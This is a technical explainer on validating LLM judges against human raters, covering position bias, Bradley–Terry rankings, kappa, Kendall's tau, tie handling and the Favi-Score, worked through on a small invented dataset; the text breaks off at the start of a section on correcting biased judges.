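# Evaluating LLM judges on more than agreement with human raters

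## How LLM judges rank models, and how agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to score the outputs of other models or to pick the better of two. Developers use such judges because open-ended work, such as a travel blog post, has no answer key for a script to check against, and human raters are slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by set rules, criteria or preferences. Benchmark builders use it more narrowly, to rank models by combining thousands of verdicts on pairs of answers.

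LLM judges make mistakes, so careful users check their verdicts against human ones. There are several ways to measure this agreement, and they can give very different results on the same data.

### From two answers to a league table

The usual procedure goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). A program sends the judge one user request and two models' answers, labelled A and B. The judge's instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a preference rating of A, B or a tie. Gu and colleagues describe other prompts, including some that force a choice between the two answers and some that split the tie into "both good" and "both bad".

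The program then asks again with the answers in the opposite order, to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Under their cautious remedy, an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Some of the recorded ties are therefore cases where the judge reversed its verdict. Another method halves the number of queries by showing each pair once, in random order, and relies on the bias cancelling out over many comparisons.

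The examples below use a small invented dataset of 100 comparisons among three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. One person gives a verdict on each comparison, and these verdicts are the human reference. The LLM judge gives two verdicts per comparison, one for each order of the answers, for a total of 200. It picks the same answer both times in 79 comparisons, calls a tie both times in 6, and changes its verdict with the order in 15. Those 15 count as ties, so the judge's final results are 79 wins and 21 ties.

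| Pair (comparisons) | Judge: first wins / tie / second wins | Person: first wins / tie / second wins | Judge's margin | Person's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash–Birch (40) | 19 / 9 / 12 | 12 / 12 / 16 | +7 | −4 |
| Ash–Cedar (30) | 18 / 6 / 6 | 16 / 8 / 6 | +12 | +10 |
| Birch–Cedar (30) | 16 / 6 / 8 | 15 / 8 / 7 | +8 | +8 |

The last two columns show the outcome margin, which is the number of comparisons the first model wins minus the number it loses. Ash beats Birch by 7 in the judge's verdicts but loses to Birch by 4 in the person's.

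The simplest way to rank the models is by win rate, counting a tie as half a win. By the judge's verdicts, Ash comes first with 44.5 points out of 70, or 64%, followed by Birch with 51% and Cedar with 33%. By the person's verdicts, Birch comes first with 59%, followed by Ash with 54% and Cedar with 35%, so the judge ranks the wrong model first.

Win rates have a flaw of their own, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out: they ignore the strength of the opponents. A model that mostly meets weak rivals will look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, deals with this by giving every system a strength s and assuming that

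P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system that leads by one unit of strength wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks systems that can read images, does this by logistic regression. Each comparison is one row of data, with +1 for the system shown first, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other system.

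Only differences in strength matter, so Cedar's strength can be set to zero. When the model is fitted to the judge's verdicts, with each tie again counted as half a win, Ash gets 0.87 and Birch 0.53, which gives Ash a 58% chance of beating Birch. When it is fitted to the person's verdicts, Ash gets 0.56 and Birch 0.68, and Ash's chance drops to 47%. Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that users add because the basic model allows only wins and losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) draws on older extensions that give ties their own probability.

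Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on human votes, also uses Bradley–Terry scores. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The platform first ranked models by Elo, the chess rating that changes after every game. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the platform switched because Bradley–Terry coefficients are better for statistical estimation.

### Checking the judge against a person

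*Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) derives its measures from a 3×3 table that sets the judge's verdicts against the person's. It uses a separate table for each pair of systems. The table below combines all 100 invented comparisons, and "first" means the model that comes first in the alphabet.

| | Judge: first better | Judge: tie | Judge: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
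| Person: first better | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| Person: tie | 10 | 14 | 4 | 28 |
| Person: second better | 5 | 4 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 53 | 21 | 26 | 100 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the individual comparisons on which judge and human give the same verdict, which total 38 + 14 + 20 = 72. The other 28 are errors, so raw agreement is 72%. Von Däniken and colleagues call this share sample-level sign accuracy.

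Some of those 72 matches would have happened anyway. Suppose the judge had kept its habits, with 53% of verdicts for the first model, 21% ties and 26% for the second, but had dealt them out at random. It would still have matched the person in 0.43 × 0.53 + 0.28 × 0.21 + 0.29 × 0.26 = 36% of cases. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

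κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.72 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.56.

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that 21 judges on one popular test set had raw agreement of 79% to 85%, excluding human ties, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51.

Raw agreement and kappa treat comparisons one at a time, but someone choosing a model wants to know which model is better overall. System-level sign accuracy is the share of model pairs for which the judge and the humans pick the same overall winner, meaning that their outcome margins have the same sign. In the invented data, the signs match for Ash–Cedar and Birch–Cedar but differ for Ash–Birch, so the accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. With three models it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so it is a coarse measure on a small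 leaderboard.

Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The judge's order is Ash, Birch, Cedar and the person's is Birch, Ash, Cedar, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If neither ranking contains ties, tau is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus one. So when each ranking follows the head-to-head results, as both do here, tau and system-level sign accuracy give the same information on different scales.

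Both figures depend not only on the judge but also on how its verdicts are turned into a ranking, including choices that builders make to save money. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single "anchor" model, which takes around 16,500. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge and the answers fixed and changed only the anchor. Tau against Chatbot Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts did not help to rank the other models against each other.

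### Where the measures came from

Most of these methods predate LLM judges. Machine translation researchers have long scored their systems with automatic metrics, and the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for over a decade to find which metrics best match human ratings. Researchers usually measured that match at the level of whole systems with Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

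Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a metric's correlation with human ratings can be badly misleading because it is very sensitive to outliers. If one or two terrible systems are included among a dozen similar ones, almost any metric will correlate well with human ratings, because almost any metric will give the terrible ones low scores. They compared systems in pairs instead.

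Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, judged metrics by pairwise comparison. They argued that the purpose of a metric is to support a binary decision about whether a new system is better than the old one. Their measure, system-level sign accuracy, is the share of system pairs for which the metric's difference and the human difference have the same sign. It ignores scale, which is useful because some metrics had quite different ranges for different languages. On 3,344 pairs of translation systems, COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, agreed with the human ranking 83.4% of the time. BLEU, an older standard metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, agreed 74.6% of the time.

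Many of those pairs were so close that the human "winner" may have been due to luck. On the 1,717 pairs where human ratings differed significantly at the 5% level, accuracy rose to 96.5% for COMET and 88.2% for BLEU. A later measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is meant to address the same problem. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) reports that it stays more stable than plain pairwise accuracy when there are fewer systems or ratings.

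Kocmi and colleagues' team at Microsoft had used BLEU to decide which new systems would get a human evaluation. On pairs of successive in-house systems, BLEU had 99.4% accuracy, the best of twelve metrics. On pairs that compared an in-house system with an outside one, its accuracy was 90.7%, while COMET's was 98.4%. They cautiously interpreted this as a sign that BLEU had screened out systems that people would have preferred. If so, the 99.4% was measured only on systems that had passed BLEU's own selection.

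Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges with people using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They had six models answer the questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 matched the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans matched each other 81% of the time. The paper's abstract reports this as "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans. Stronger judges have since replaced GPT-4, but judge validation still relies heavily on raw agreement, as Norman and colleagues complain.

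In the paper, GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time when the two models were of similar quality, and nearly always when one was far better. A single agreement figure therefore depends on which models are in the test, and a judge's score can rise without the judge improving if the pairs are easier.

### Why ties matter

The 85% also leaves out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. A random judge would score 33% with ties and 50% without. Leaving out ties also reduced the number of votes behind GPT-4's figure from 1,343 to 859.

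Papers differ in which ties they leave out. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, drops every comparison that either rater called a tie. Norman and colleagues drop only those that the human called a tie, so a judge's tie on any other comparison counts as a mismatch. Both cite Zheng and colleagues for the method. In the invented data, the first rule leaves 65 comparisons with 58 matches, or 89% agreement. The second leaves 72 comparisons with the same 58 matches, or 81%. Including all ties gives 72%, so the same verdicts can produce agreement figures 17 points apart.

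Excluding ties can also hide differences between judges. On Chatbot Arena votes, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with people 87%, 83% and 84% of the time when ties were excluded, which makes the judges look almost equally good. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 54% and 53%. The weaker judges contradicted themselves more often when the order of the answers changed. Each contradiction was counted as a tie, so excluding ties hid this inconsistency. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar pattern in judging search results: the models tied on about 24% to over 45% of pairs, but each was more than 85% accurate on the pairs where it did choose.

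Human raters often give two outputs the same score, with good reason. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined WMT ratings in which expert translators marked each error and its severity. Two flawless translations get the same score under this scheme, and 53% of English–German pairs tied. Metrics that produce decimal scores rarely tie, with Metric-X doing so on 0.7% of those pairs and COMET-22 on 1.3%. GPT-4 tied on 70% of them when it scored each translation, because it used only a few distinct scores. LLM judges that grade one answer at a time often have this problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports ties on 67% of pairs for such a judge. On 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was better, comparing the two directly produced a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

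This makes Kendall's tau unreliable when researchers apply it to single translations, where ties are very common. WMT had used several versions of tau, and Deutsch and colleagues built a small example to show what was wrong with them. Six translations have human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six wrong, because it ranks four translations that the humans tied. Three of WMT's versions give the second metric 1.0 and the first only 0.78, because they skip every pair that the humans tied. On real data, GPT-4 as a translation scorer came first out of 18 under one version of tau and fifteenth under another.

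The proposed replacement is plain accuracy over all pairs, counting a correctly predicted tie as a match. This is fairer to judges that call ties, but it penalizes those that never do. In the invented data, the person called 28 ties, so a judge that never calls one cannot score above 72%, even if it gets every other comparison right.

The proposal therefore has a second half, tie calibration, which treats any two scores closer than a threshold ε as a tie. The procedure tries the score differences that occur in the data as candidates for ε and keeps the one that gives the highest agreement with people. Suppose a judge scores every answer in the invented data from 0 to 100 and never repeats a score. It gets 60 of the 72 decisive comparisons right and none of the 28 ties, for 60% agreement. Suppose also that 26 comparisons have gaps under 3 points, that people called 17 of these ties, and that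 the judge had 5 of the other 9 right. Setting ε to 3 gains the judge 17 matches and loses it 5, which raises agreement to 72%.

Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that tie calibration has limits. They choose the threshold on the same data they use to grade the metric. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not carry over from one year's ratings to the next, probably because the share of human ties had jumped from 23% to 41%. The ties it creates can also be inconsistent, since the first answer can tie with the second and the second with the third while the first and third do not tie. Finally, a metric that ties everything still scored 53.4% on English–German, against 60.5% for the best real metric. Its kappa would be zero, as it is for any rater who always gives the same verdict.

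Even when ties are scored correctly, they still have to be interpreted. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) argues that a tie's meaning depends on the pair of answers. If the answers have the same content and differ only in that one displays citations, a tie shows that the citations didn't sway the judge. But when one answer is moderately better, a tie shows that the judge has lost the ability to tell them apart. Leaderboards treat both kinds of tie the same way. In the rating systems that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes, every draw pulls the two models' ratings together, as though it were evidence that the models are equally strong. Some of those draws may result only from position bias if the order-swap rule is used.

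### Which model do the errors help?

The judge made 12 errors in the 40 comparisons between Ash and Birch, and 10 of them helped Ash. Calling a tie when the person preferred Birch also helps Ash, though less than giving Ash the win. A second judge could give the same verdicts on the other two pairs and also make 12 errors on this one, but with 6 helping each model and none giving the win to the model the person judged worse. Its outcome margin for Ash–Birch would be −4, the same as the person's.

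| Measure | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (sample-level sign accuracy) | 72% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| System-level sign accuracy | 67% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Raw agreement and kappa do not distinguish the two judges, even though one ranks the models correctly and the other puts the wrong model first.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, showed a related failure in simulation. Their simulated judges all picked the human's winner exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The ranking got sharply worse as the mistakes shifted from an even spread towards pairs of very unequal quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the result) by exactly the gap in strength between the two systems,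 so mistakes on unequal pairs have a larger effect. With the person's strengths, that gap is 0.12 for Ash against Birch but 0.68 for Birch against Cedar. Brocai and Becker conclude that errors on close pairs do little harm to the ranking because they are mostly noise and average out.

That holds if the errors are noise. The first judge's errors were all on the closest pair, and they did not average out because nearly all of them favored the same model. A judge that leans toward one model needs the fewest errors to change the winner when the pair is close.

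The system-level measures detect the wrong winner, but they don't show which system gained. If the errors had lifted Cedar above Ash instead and left the rest of the order unchanged, system-level sign accuracy would still be 67% and tau would still be 0.33. The measures also don't change until a pair of systems switches order. If the person had preferred Ash by a single comparison, the judge's margin of +7 would have counted as a success, even though it turned a near-draw into a comfortable win. Von Däniken and colleagues object to sign accuracy at both levels because it counts a metric's mistakes but ignores how they are distributed between the systems, which their Favi-Score is designed to measure.

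## The Favi-Score: measuring which system a judge's errors help

If a judge calls a tie when the person preferred Birch, Birch loses a win. If the judge picks Ash, Birch loses a win and Ash gains one, so the margin between them moves twice as far. The Favi-Score of von Däniken and colleagues averages these changes in the margin over all of a judge's errors on one pair of systems.

### The definition

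We can score each verdict as +1 if the first system wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if the second system wins. The judge's score minus the person's gives the size and direction of an error. A positive result means the error helped the first system, and the result always lies between −2 and 2.

The table below applies these costs to the 40 comparisons between Ash and Birch in the invented dataset, with Ash as the first system. Each cell gives the number of comparisons, with the cost per comparison in brackets.

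| | Judge: Ash better | Judge: tie | Judge: Birch better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: Ash better | 11 (0) | 1 (−1) | 0 (−2) |
| Person: tie | 5 (+1) | 6 (0) | 1 (−1) |
| Person: Birch better | 3 (+2) | 2 (+1) | 11 (0) |

Von Däniken and colleagues call the nine numbers in brackets the error cost matrix, W. If C_mn is the number of comparisons on which the person gave verdict m and the judge gave verdict n, and E is the total number of errors, the Favi-Score is

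Φ = Σ W_mn C_mn / E.

The judge made 12 errors here. The ten that helped Ash moved the margin 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 13 wins towards Ash, and the two that helped Birch moved it 2 wins back. The score is (13 − 2) / 12 = 0.92, so the average error moved the margin almost one win towards Ash.

There is a quicker way to get the same number, which the paper calls Lemma 1:

Φ = (judge's outcome margin − person's outcome margin) / E.

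Von Däniken and colleagues prove this by checking all nine combinations of verdicts. It also follows from writing verdicts as numbers. Each rater's numbers add up to that rater's margin, so the differences between the judge's numbers and the person's add up to the gap between their margins. Correct verdicts have a difference of zero, so only errors contribute to the gap. For Ash and Birch, the gap is 7 − (−4) = 11, and dividing by 12 errors gives 0.92 again.

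The second judge in the earlier example also made 12 errors on this pair, but its margin matched the person's, so its Favi-Score is 0 even though the two judges have the same raw agreement.

Lemma 1 depends on the exact weights. If giving the win to the wrong system were weighted at 5 instead of 2, on the view that it is far worse than missing a tie, the score would no longer measure the change in the margin. Von Däniken and colleagues accept that other definitions are possible, such as one based on how the errors affect a significance test.

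### Five worked tables

The paper illustrates the score with five small tables, C1 to C5. In the first four, the human reference has 100 wins for each system and 100 ties, so the human margin is zero. C5 has 1,000 comparisons and a human margin of +300. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the change in the margin per 100 comparisons.

| Table | The judge's errors | Sample-level sign accuracy | Judge's margin | Favi-Score | Shift per 100 comparisons |
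|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10 of the second system's wins go to the first | 96.7% | +20 | 2 | +6.7 |
| C2 | 10 of the second system's wins become ties | 96.7% | +10 | 1 | +3.3 |
| C3 | 10 wins go to the wrong system in each direction | 93.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C4 | 10 of the second system's wins go to the first, and 10 of the first system's wins become ties | 93.3% | +10 | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| C5 | 480 errors of all six kinds | 52.0% | +250 | −0.104 | −5.0 |

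C1 and C2 have the same number of errors, all in the same direction, but those in C1 are twice as severe. C3 is C1 with ten more errors in the opposite direction, so the judge gets worse at single comparisons while its Favi-Score falls from the maximum to zero. In C4, the same number of errors help each system, but those that help the first are more severe.

C5 is closer to what real data look like:

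| | Judge: first better | Judge: tie | Judge: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: first better | 360 | 180 | 60 | 600 |
| Person: tie | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Person: second better | 90 | 90 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 470 | 310 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the judge's 480 errors, 200 help the first system and 280 help the second. Full reversals count twice, and they make up 90 of the errors that help the first system and 60 of those that help the second. The weighted totals are therefore +290 and −340, which sum to −50. Dividing by 480 gives −0.104, which von Däniken and colleagues describe as slight favour for the second system.

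C1 has the highest possible score and C5 has a score close to zero, yet the two judges shift the margin by similar amounts, 6.7 and 5.0 points. This happens because the Favi-Score doesn't measure how often a judge is wrong. If the judge in C1 got another million comparisons right, its accuracy would approach 100% and its score would still be 2. Von Däniken and colleagues point out that the score doesn't depend on the size of the test set, and they recommend reporting it alongside sign accuracy.

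### When the errors change the winner

The two measures fit together in a simple formula. It is not in the paper, but it follows from Lemma 1 in one step. Let n be the number of comparisons and a the sample-level sign accuracy, so that the share of errors E / n is 1 − a. Multiplying both sides of Lemma 1 by E / n gives

change in margin per comparison = (1 − a) × Φ.

If m is the human margin per comparison, the judge's margin per comparison is m + (1 − a)Φ. When (1 − a)Φ and m have opposite signs, the judge picks the wrong winner if (1 − a)Φ is larger in size and reports a draw if the two are equal in size.

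For Ash and Birch, the human margin is −4/40, or 10 points in Birch's favour. The judge's accuracy on this pair is 70% and its Favi-Score is 0.92, so its errors move the margin by 0.30 × 0.92 ≈ 0.275, or 27.5 points, towards Ash. Birch's 10-point lead becomes a 17.5-point lead for Ash, which matches the judge's margin of 7/40.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two systems even when it is usually right. Suppose people prefer one system in 55 of 100 comparisons and the other in 45. A judge with 90% accuracy makes ten errors. If all ten turn a win for the leader into a win for the other system, the Favi-Score has a magnitude of 2 and the margin shifts by 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, or 20 points. The first system then loses 45 to 55.

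The next table shows the shift, in percentage points, for several combinations. If the judge's errors favour the system that is behind in the human ratings, the judge reverses any lead smaller than the shift.

| Sample-level sign accuracy | Favi-Score of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 70% | 3 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

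The column for a score of 2 is the worst case. Accuracy alone limits the damage a judge's errors can do, though agreement figures are seldom used to work out that limit. A judge with 95% accuracy cannot overturn a lead of more than 10 points, however strongly its errors favour one side. At 70%, which was about GPT-4's accuracy on models of similar quality in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the limit is 60 points, which rules out very little.

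Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives a similar condition for a company comparing a new version of its product with the old one, using a judge that passes or fails each answer separately. In the worked example, the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, but is three percentage points less likely to pass a good answer if the new version wrote it. A true improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

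### Does a low score protect the ranking?

According to Lemma 2 in the paper, the judge and the person agree on the overall winner of the pair when the score is exactly zero. This is correct because, by Lemma 1, a score of zero means the two margins are equal, so they have the same sign.

It holds even for a judge that is never right. Suppose people prefer the first system 60 times and the second 40 times. The judge calls a tie in 50 of the first system's wins and gives the other 10 to the second system. It gives 30 of the second system's wins to the first and calls a tie in the other 10. Every verdict is wrong, but the judge's totals for the first system are 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, which give the same +20 margin as the human reference.

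The result also extends to whole leaderboards, although von Däniken and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. If a tie counts as half a win, a system's points against an opponent depend only on the number of comparisons and the margin. So if the Favi-Score is zero on every pair, each system's win rate is unchanged. Its Bradley–Terry strength is also unchanged, because the fit depends only on each system's total points and how often each pair was compared.

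The converse of Lemma 2 does not hold, because a judge can pick the right winner in every pair and still overstate or understate the margins.

Unless a judge's score is exactly zero, its accuracy strongly affects how far its errors shift the margin between the systems. A score of 0.1 shifts the margin by half a point if the judge is 95% accurate and by 5 points if it is 50% accurate. Whether 5 points is enough to change the winner depends on the lead. Von Däniken and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from Lemma 2 that a judge with a low score will usually rank the systems correctly, no matter how often it is wrong on single comparisons.

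So the claim is least reliable for inaccurate judges and close pairs, and judges tend to be less accurate on close pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines how researchers test evaluations of long answers, found that automatic evaluators agreed less with experts when the systems were close in quality. The experts also agreed less with each other. Because a close pair combines a small lead with more judge errors, a modest Favi-Score can be enough to reverse the result. Fiedler (2026) similarly warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a small leftover bias can make one of two nearly tied systems look like the winner.

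The paper illustrates the claim with BertScore, a metric that compares texts using a language model's internal representations. On ratings of factual consistency in summaries, BertScore agreed with people on only 5% of single comparisons but picked the right winner for 79% of system pairs, with an average Favi-Score of 0.29. That is impressive for such low accuracy, but BertScore still got about a fifth of the pairs wrong, and an average score of 0.29 with errors on 95% of comparisons implies a typical shift of roughly 28 points.

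A safer claim is that the winner will not change if the shift, (1 − a) times the size of the Favi-Score, is smaller than the winner's lead per comparison in the human ratings. A low Favi-Score and high accuracy both make the shift smaller.

### Non-zero scores from judges with no preference

The definition of "favouritism" covers any imbalance in the errors, although the word suggests that the judge prefers one system, perhaps for its style or its maker. Some imbalances arise even if the judge treats both systems alike. The paper does not work through these cases, so the calculations below are additions to it.

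Random errors can look like favouritism towards the weaker system. Suppose there are no ties and people prefer the first system in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. If the judge gets a random 10% of the comparisons wrong, about 60 of its errors will turn wins for the first system into wins for the second, and about 40 will do the reverse, because the first system has more wins. The judge's result is then about 580 to 420, so the margin falls from 200 to about 160. Dividing the change of −40 by the 100 errors gives a score of about −0.4, which is negative because the errors helped the second system overall.

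The general formula is easy to derive. If the first system has w wins, the second has l, and the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, then

change in margin = −2e(w − l), and number of errors = e(w + l).

Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels the error rate and leaves an expected score of −2(w − l) / (w + l), or minus twice the human margin per comparison. At an error rate of 30%, the 600-to-400 pair would still score −0.4. On a pair that people split 900 to 100, the same harmless judge would score −1.6, close to the most extreme value possible.

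Despite these scores, random errors do not change the winner in expectation unless the judge is wrong more than half the time. They multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, which makes it smaller but keeps its sign. Fiedler's formula for a judged win rate leads to the same result. If people prefer system A with probability π, the judge prefers it with probability

p = πq₁ + (1 − π)(1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the judge's accuracy when A is better and q₀ its accuracy when A is worse. Setting both to 90% turns a true win rate of 60% into 58%. Schultzberg finds the same pattern for pass-or-fail scores: equal accuracy on both versions of a product only rescales the difference between them, and unequal accuracy can reverse it.

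A score of zero requires equal numbers of errors in each direction, which means unequal error rates on an uneven pair. On the 600-to-400 pair, a judge with 100 errors scores zero only if it makes 50 in each direction, getting 8.3% of the stronger system's wins wrong and 12.5% of the weaker system's. Someone who thinks a fair judge should be equally accurate on both sides would find this judge slightly unfair to the weaker system.

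Extra ties have a similar effect. If the judge turns a random 10% of the wins and losses into ties, the result is 540 wins, 100 ties and 360 losses. The margin falls from 200 to 180, and the score is −0.2. The order-swap rule can create errors of this kind.

**Breaking human ties.** A judge that calls far fewer ties than people do can instead widen the leader's margin. Suppose people give the first system 30 wins and the second 20, and call 50 ties. The judge agrees with all 50 decisive verdicts but never calls a tie. If it splits the 50 ties in the same 30-to-20 ratio, its result is 60 to 40, and the first system's lead doubles from 10 to 20. All 50 broken ties count as errors, 30 favouring the first system and 20 the second, so the score is (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2 in the first system's favour.

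This depends on how the judge breaks the ties. If it picked a winner at random each time, the margin would stay the same on average. But human raters often record a tie because the rating scale is too coarse to show a small difference, and the stronger system may well be slightly better in most of those cases. The judge's "errors" would then be finer distinctions than the raters made.

The paper's first real example is similar. On 1,315 translations, human raters rated the system Online-W above JDExploreAcademy in 24.1% of cases and below it in 18.6%, a lead of 5.5 points. COMET-22, the neural translation metric, rated Online-W higher in 57.5% and lower in 42.2%, a lead of 15.3 points. Von Däniken and colleagues say a measure of favouritism should catch this wider margin, because a significance test on COMET-22's ratings would make Online-W's lead look much more certain than it is in the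 human data.

But the human ratings were tied in 57.3% of cases, and COMET-22's scores in only 0.3%. If COMET-22 had agreed with every decisive human verdict and split the ties in the same ratio as those verdicts, the lead would have grown to almost 13 points. Tie-breaking could account for about three-quarters of the increase. COMET-22 surely got some decisive comparisons wrong too, so this does not show how much of the rest is real preference. A low Favi-Score can also be misleading. COMET-22 broke nearly all the human ties, so at least 57% of its verdicts were errors by this definition, and its Favi-Score on the pair can be no higher than about 0.17, even though the lead nearly tripled.

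Scoring ties and decisive verdicts separately, as Deutsch and colleagues do for metrics, would help here. One figure shows how many human ties the metric finds, and another shows how many decisive pairs it ranks correctly. A judge that ranks most decisive pairs correctly but often picks a winner where humans saw a tie has a different problem from one that reverses human preferences.

Random errors pull the score towards the weaker system, and breaking ties often pushes it towards the stronger one. These effects can cancel out or leave the score far from zero, so its distance from zero does not prove whether the judge has a preference. It is more informative to compare the score with what an even-handed judge with the same kinds of errors would get.

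Comparing the judge in C5 with an even-handed one changes which system it appears to favour. The C5 judge reversed 10% of the first system's wins and 30% of the second's. An even-handed judge making the same number of reversals, 150, would take about 100 from the first system and 50 from the second. It would also turn 30% of each system's wins into ties, as the C5 judge did, and split the 60 broken ties equally. The first system's margin would then fall by 190 instead of 50, for a score of about −0.40. Taken alone, the actual score of −0.104 suggests slight favour for the second system, but it is much closer to zero than −0.40, so the judge's errors hurt the first system less than an even-handed judge's would have.

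Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five real LLM judges with a random-error baseline. Every judge's rank correlation with the human votes fell within the range that random errors would produce, but they note that a ranking of nine systems is too short to show whether the errors were random.

### Limits of the score

Von Däniken and colleagues treat the human ratings as correct, while acknowledging that human raters have problems of their own. The score is therefore relative to one set of ratings. Swapping the judge and the person in the table would reverse the score's sign but leave its size the same. A score of 0.92 towards Ash could mean that the judge leans towards Ash or that the person leans towards Birch, and there is no way to tell which from the calculation.

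Two judges' Favi-Scores are directly comparable if both judges rate the same pair of systems against the same human ratings. Von Däniken and colleagues are more cautious about comparing scores across different pairs of systems, because that assumes the human ratings are consistent across pairs. Such scores are also hard to compare because, under the random-error formula, the same judge making the same kind of errors would get −0.4 on one pair and −1.6 on another.

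The score is unstable when there are few errors. With one error, it can only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. More accurate judges are affected most, because they make fewer errors to average. Von Däniken and colleagues suggest that a full probabilistic treatment might help but leave it to others. A rough version is to treat the values assigned to the errors as a random sample and compute a standard error for their average. For Ash and Birch, this gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.5 around the score of 0.92, which is based on 12 errors, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain.

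Medical statistics has older tools for the same problem. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They disagreed on seven dogs, and the same vet was more lenient in six of those cases. The bias index, the difference between the shares of dogs that the two vets passed, was 0.08. When there are no ties, this index is half the change in margin per comparison.

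If we treat one vet's verdicts as the reference, the other's Favi-Score has a very high absolute value of 10 / 7 = 1.43. But McNemar's test, a standard check for whether disagreements lean in one direction, gave a p-value of 0.059, and an exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.125. A six-to-one split can easily happen by chance, and the same doubt would apply to a judge that made seven errors on a pair of systems.

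Finally, the score can show that a judge's errors favor one system, but it does not provide a way to fix this. Von Däniken and colleagues say that one could try to spread the errors more evenly, but that it is unclear how to do this in practice. Simply aiming for a lower score would be a poor goal, since a judge can reach zero by making additional mistakes in the other direction, as the step from C1 to C3 shows. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, a follow-up by von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), offers a plausible cause, which is that the same metric score can correspond to different human-rated quality depending on which system produced the output. It does not offer a way to build metrics without this flaw.

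## Statistical theory: correcting a biased judge with human labels

Running a judge on more benchmark prompts reduces the random error in its ranking, the error that comes from the chance selection of prompts. It doesn't reduce bias, the part of the error that stays the same however many prompts there are.

In the Ash and Birch example, suppose that the judge continues to judge as it did on their 40 comparisons, and that people in general share the person's verdicts, so that Birch's true lead is 10 points.

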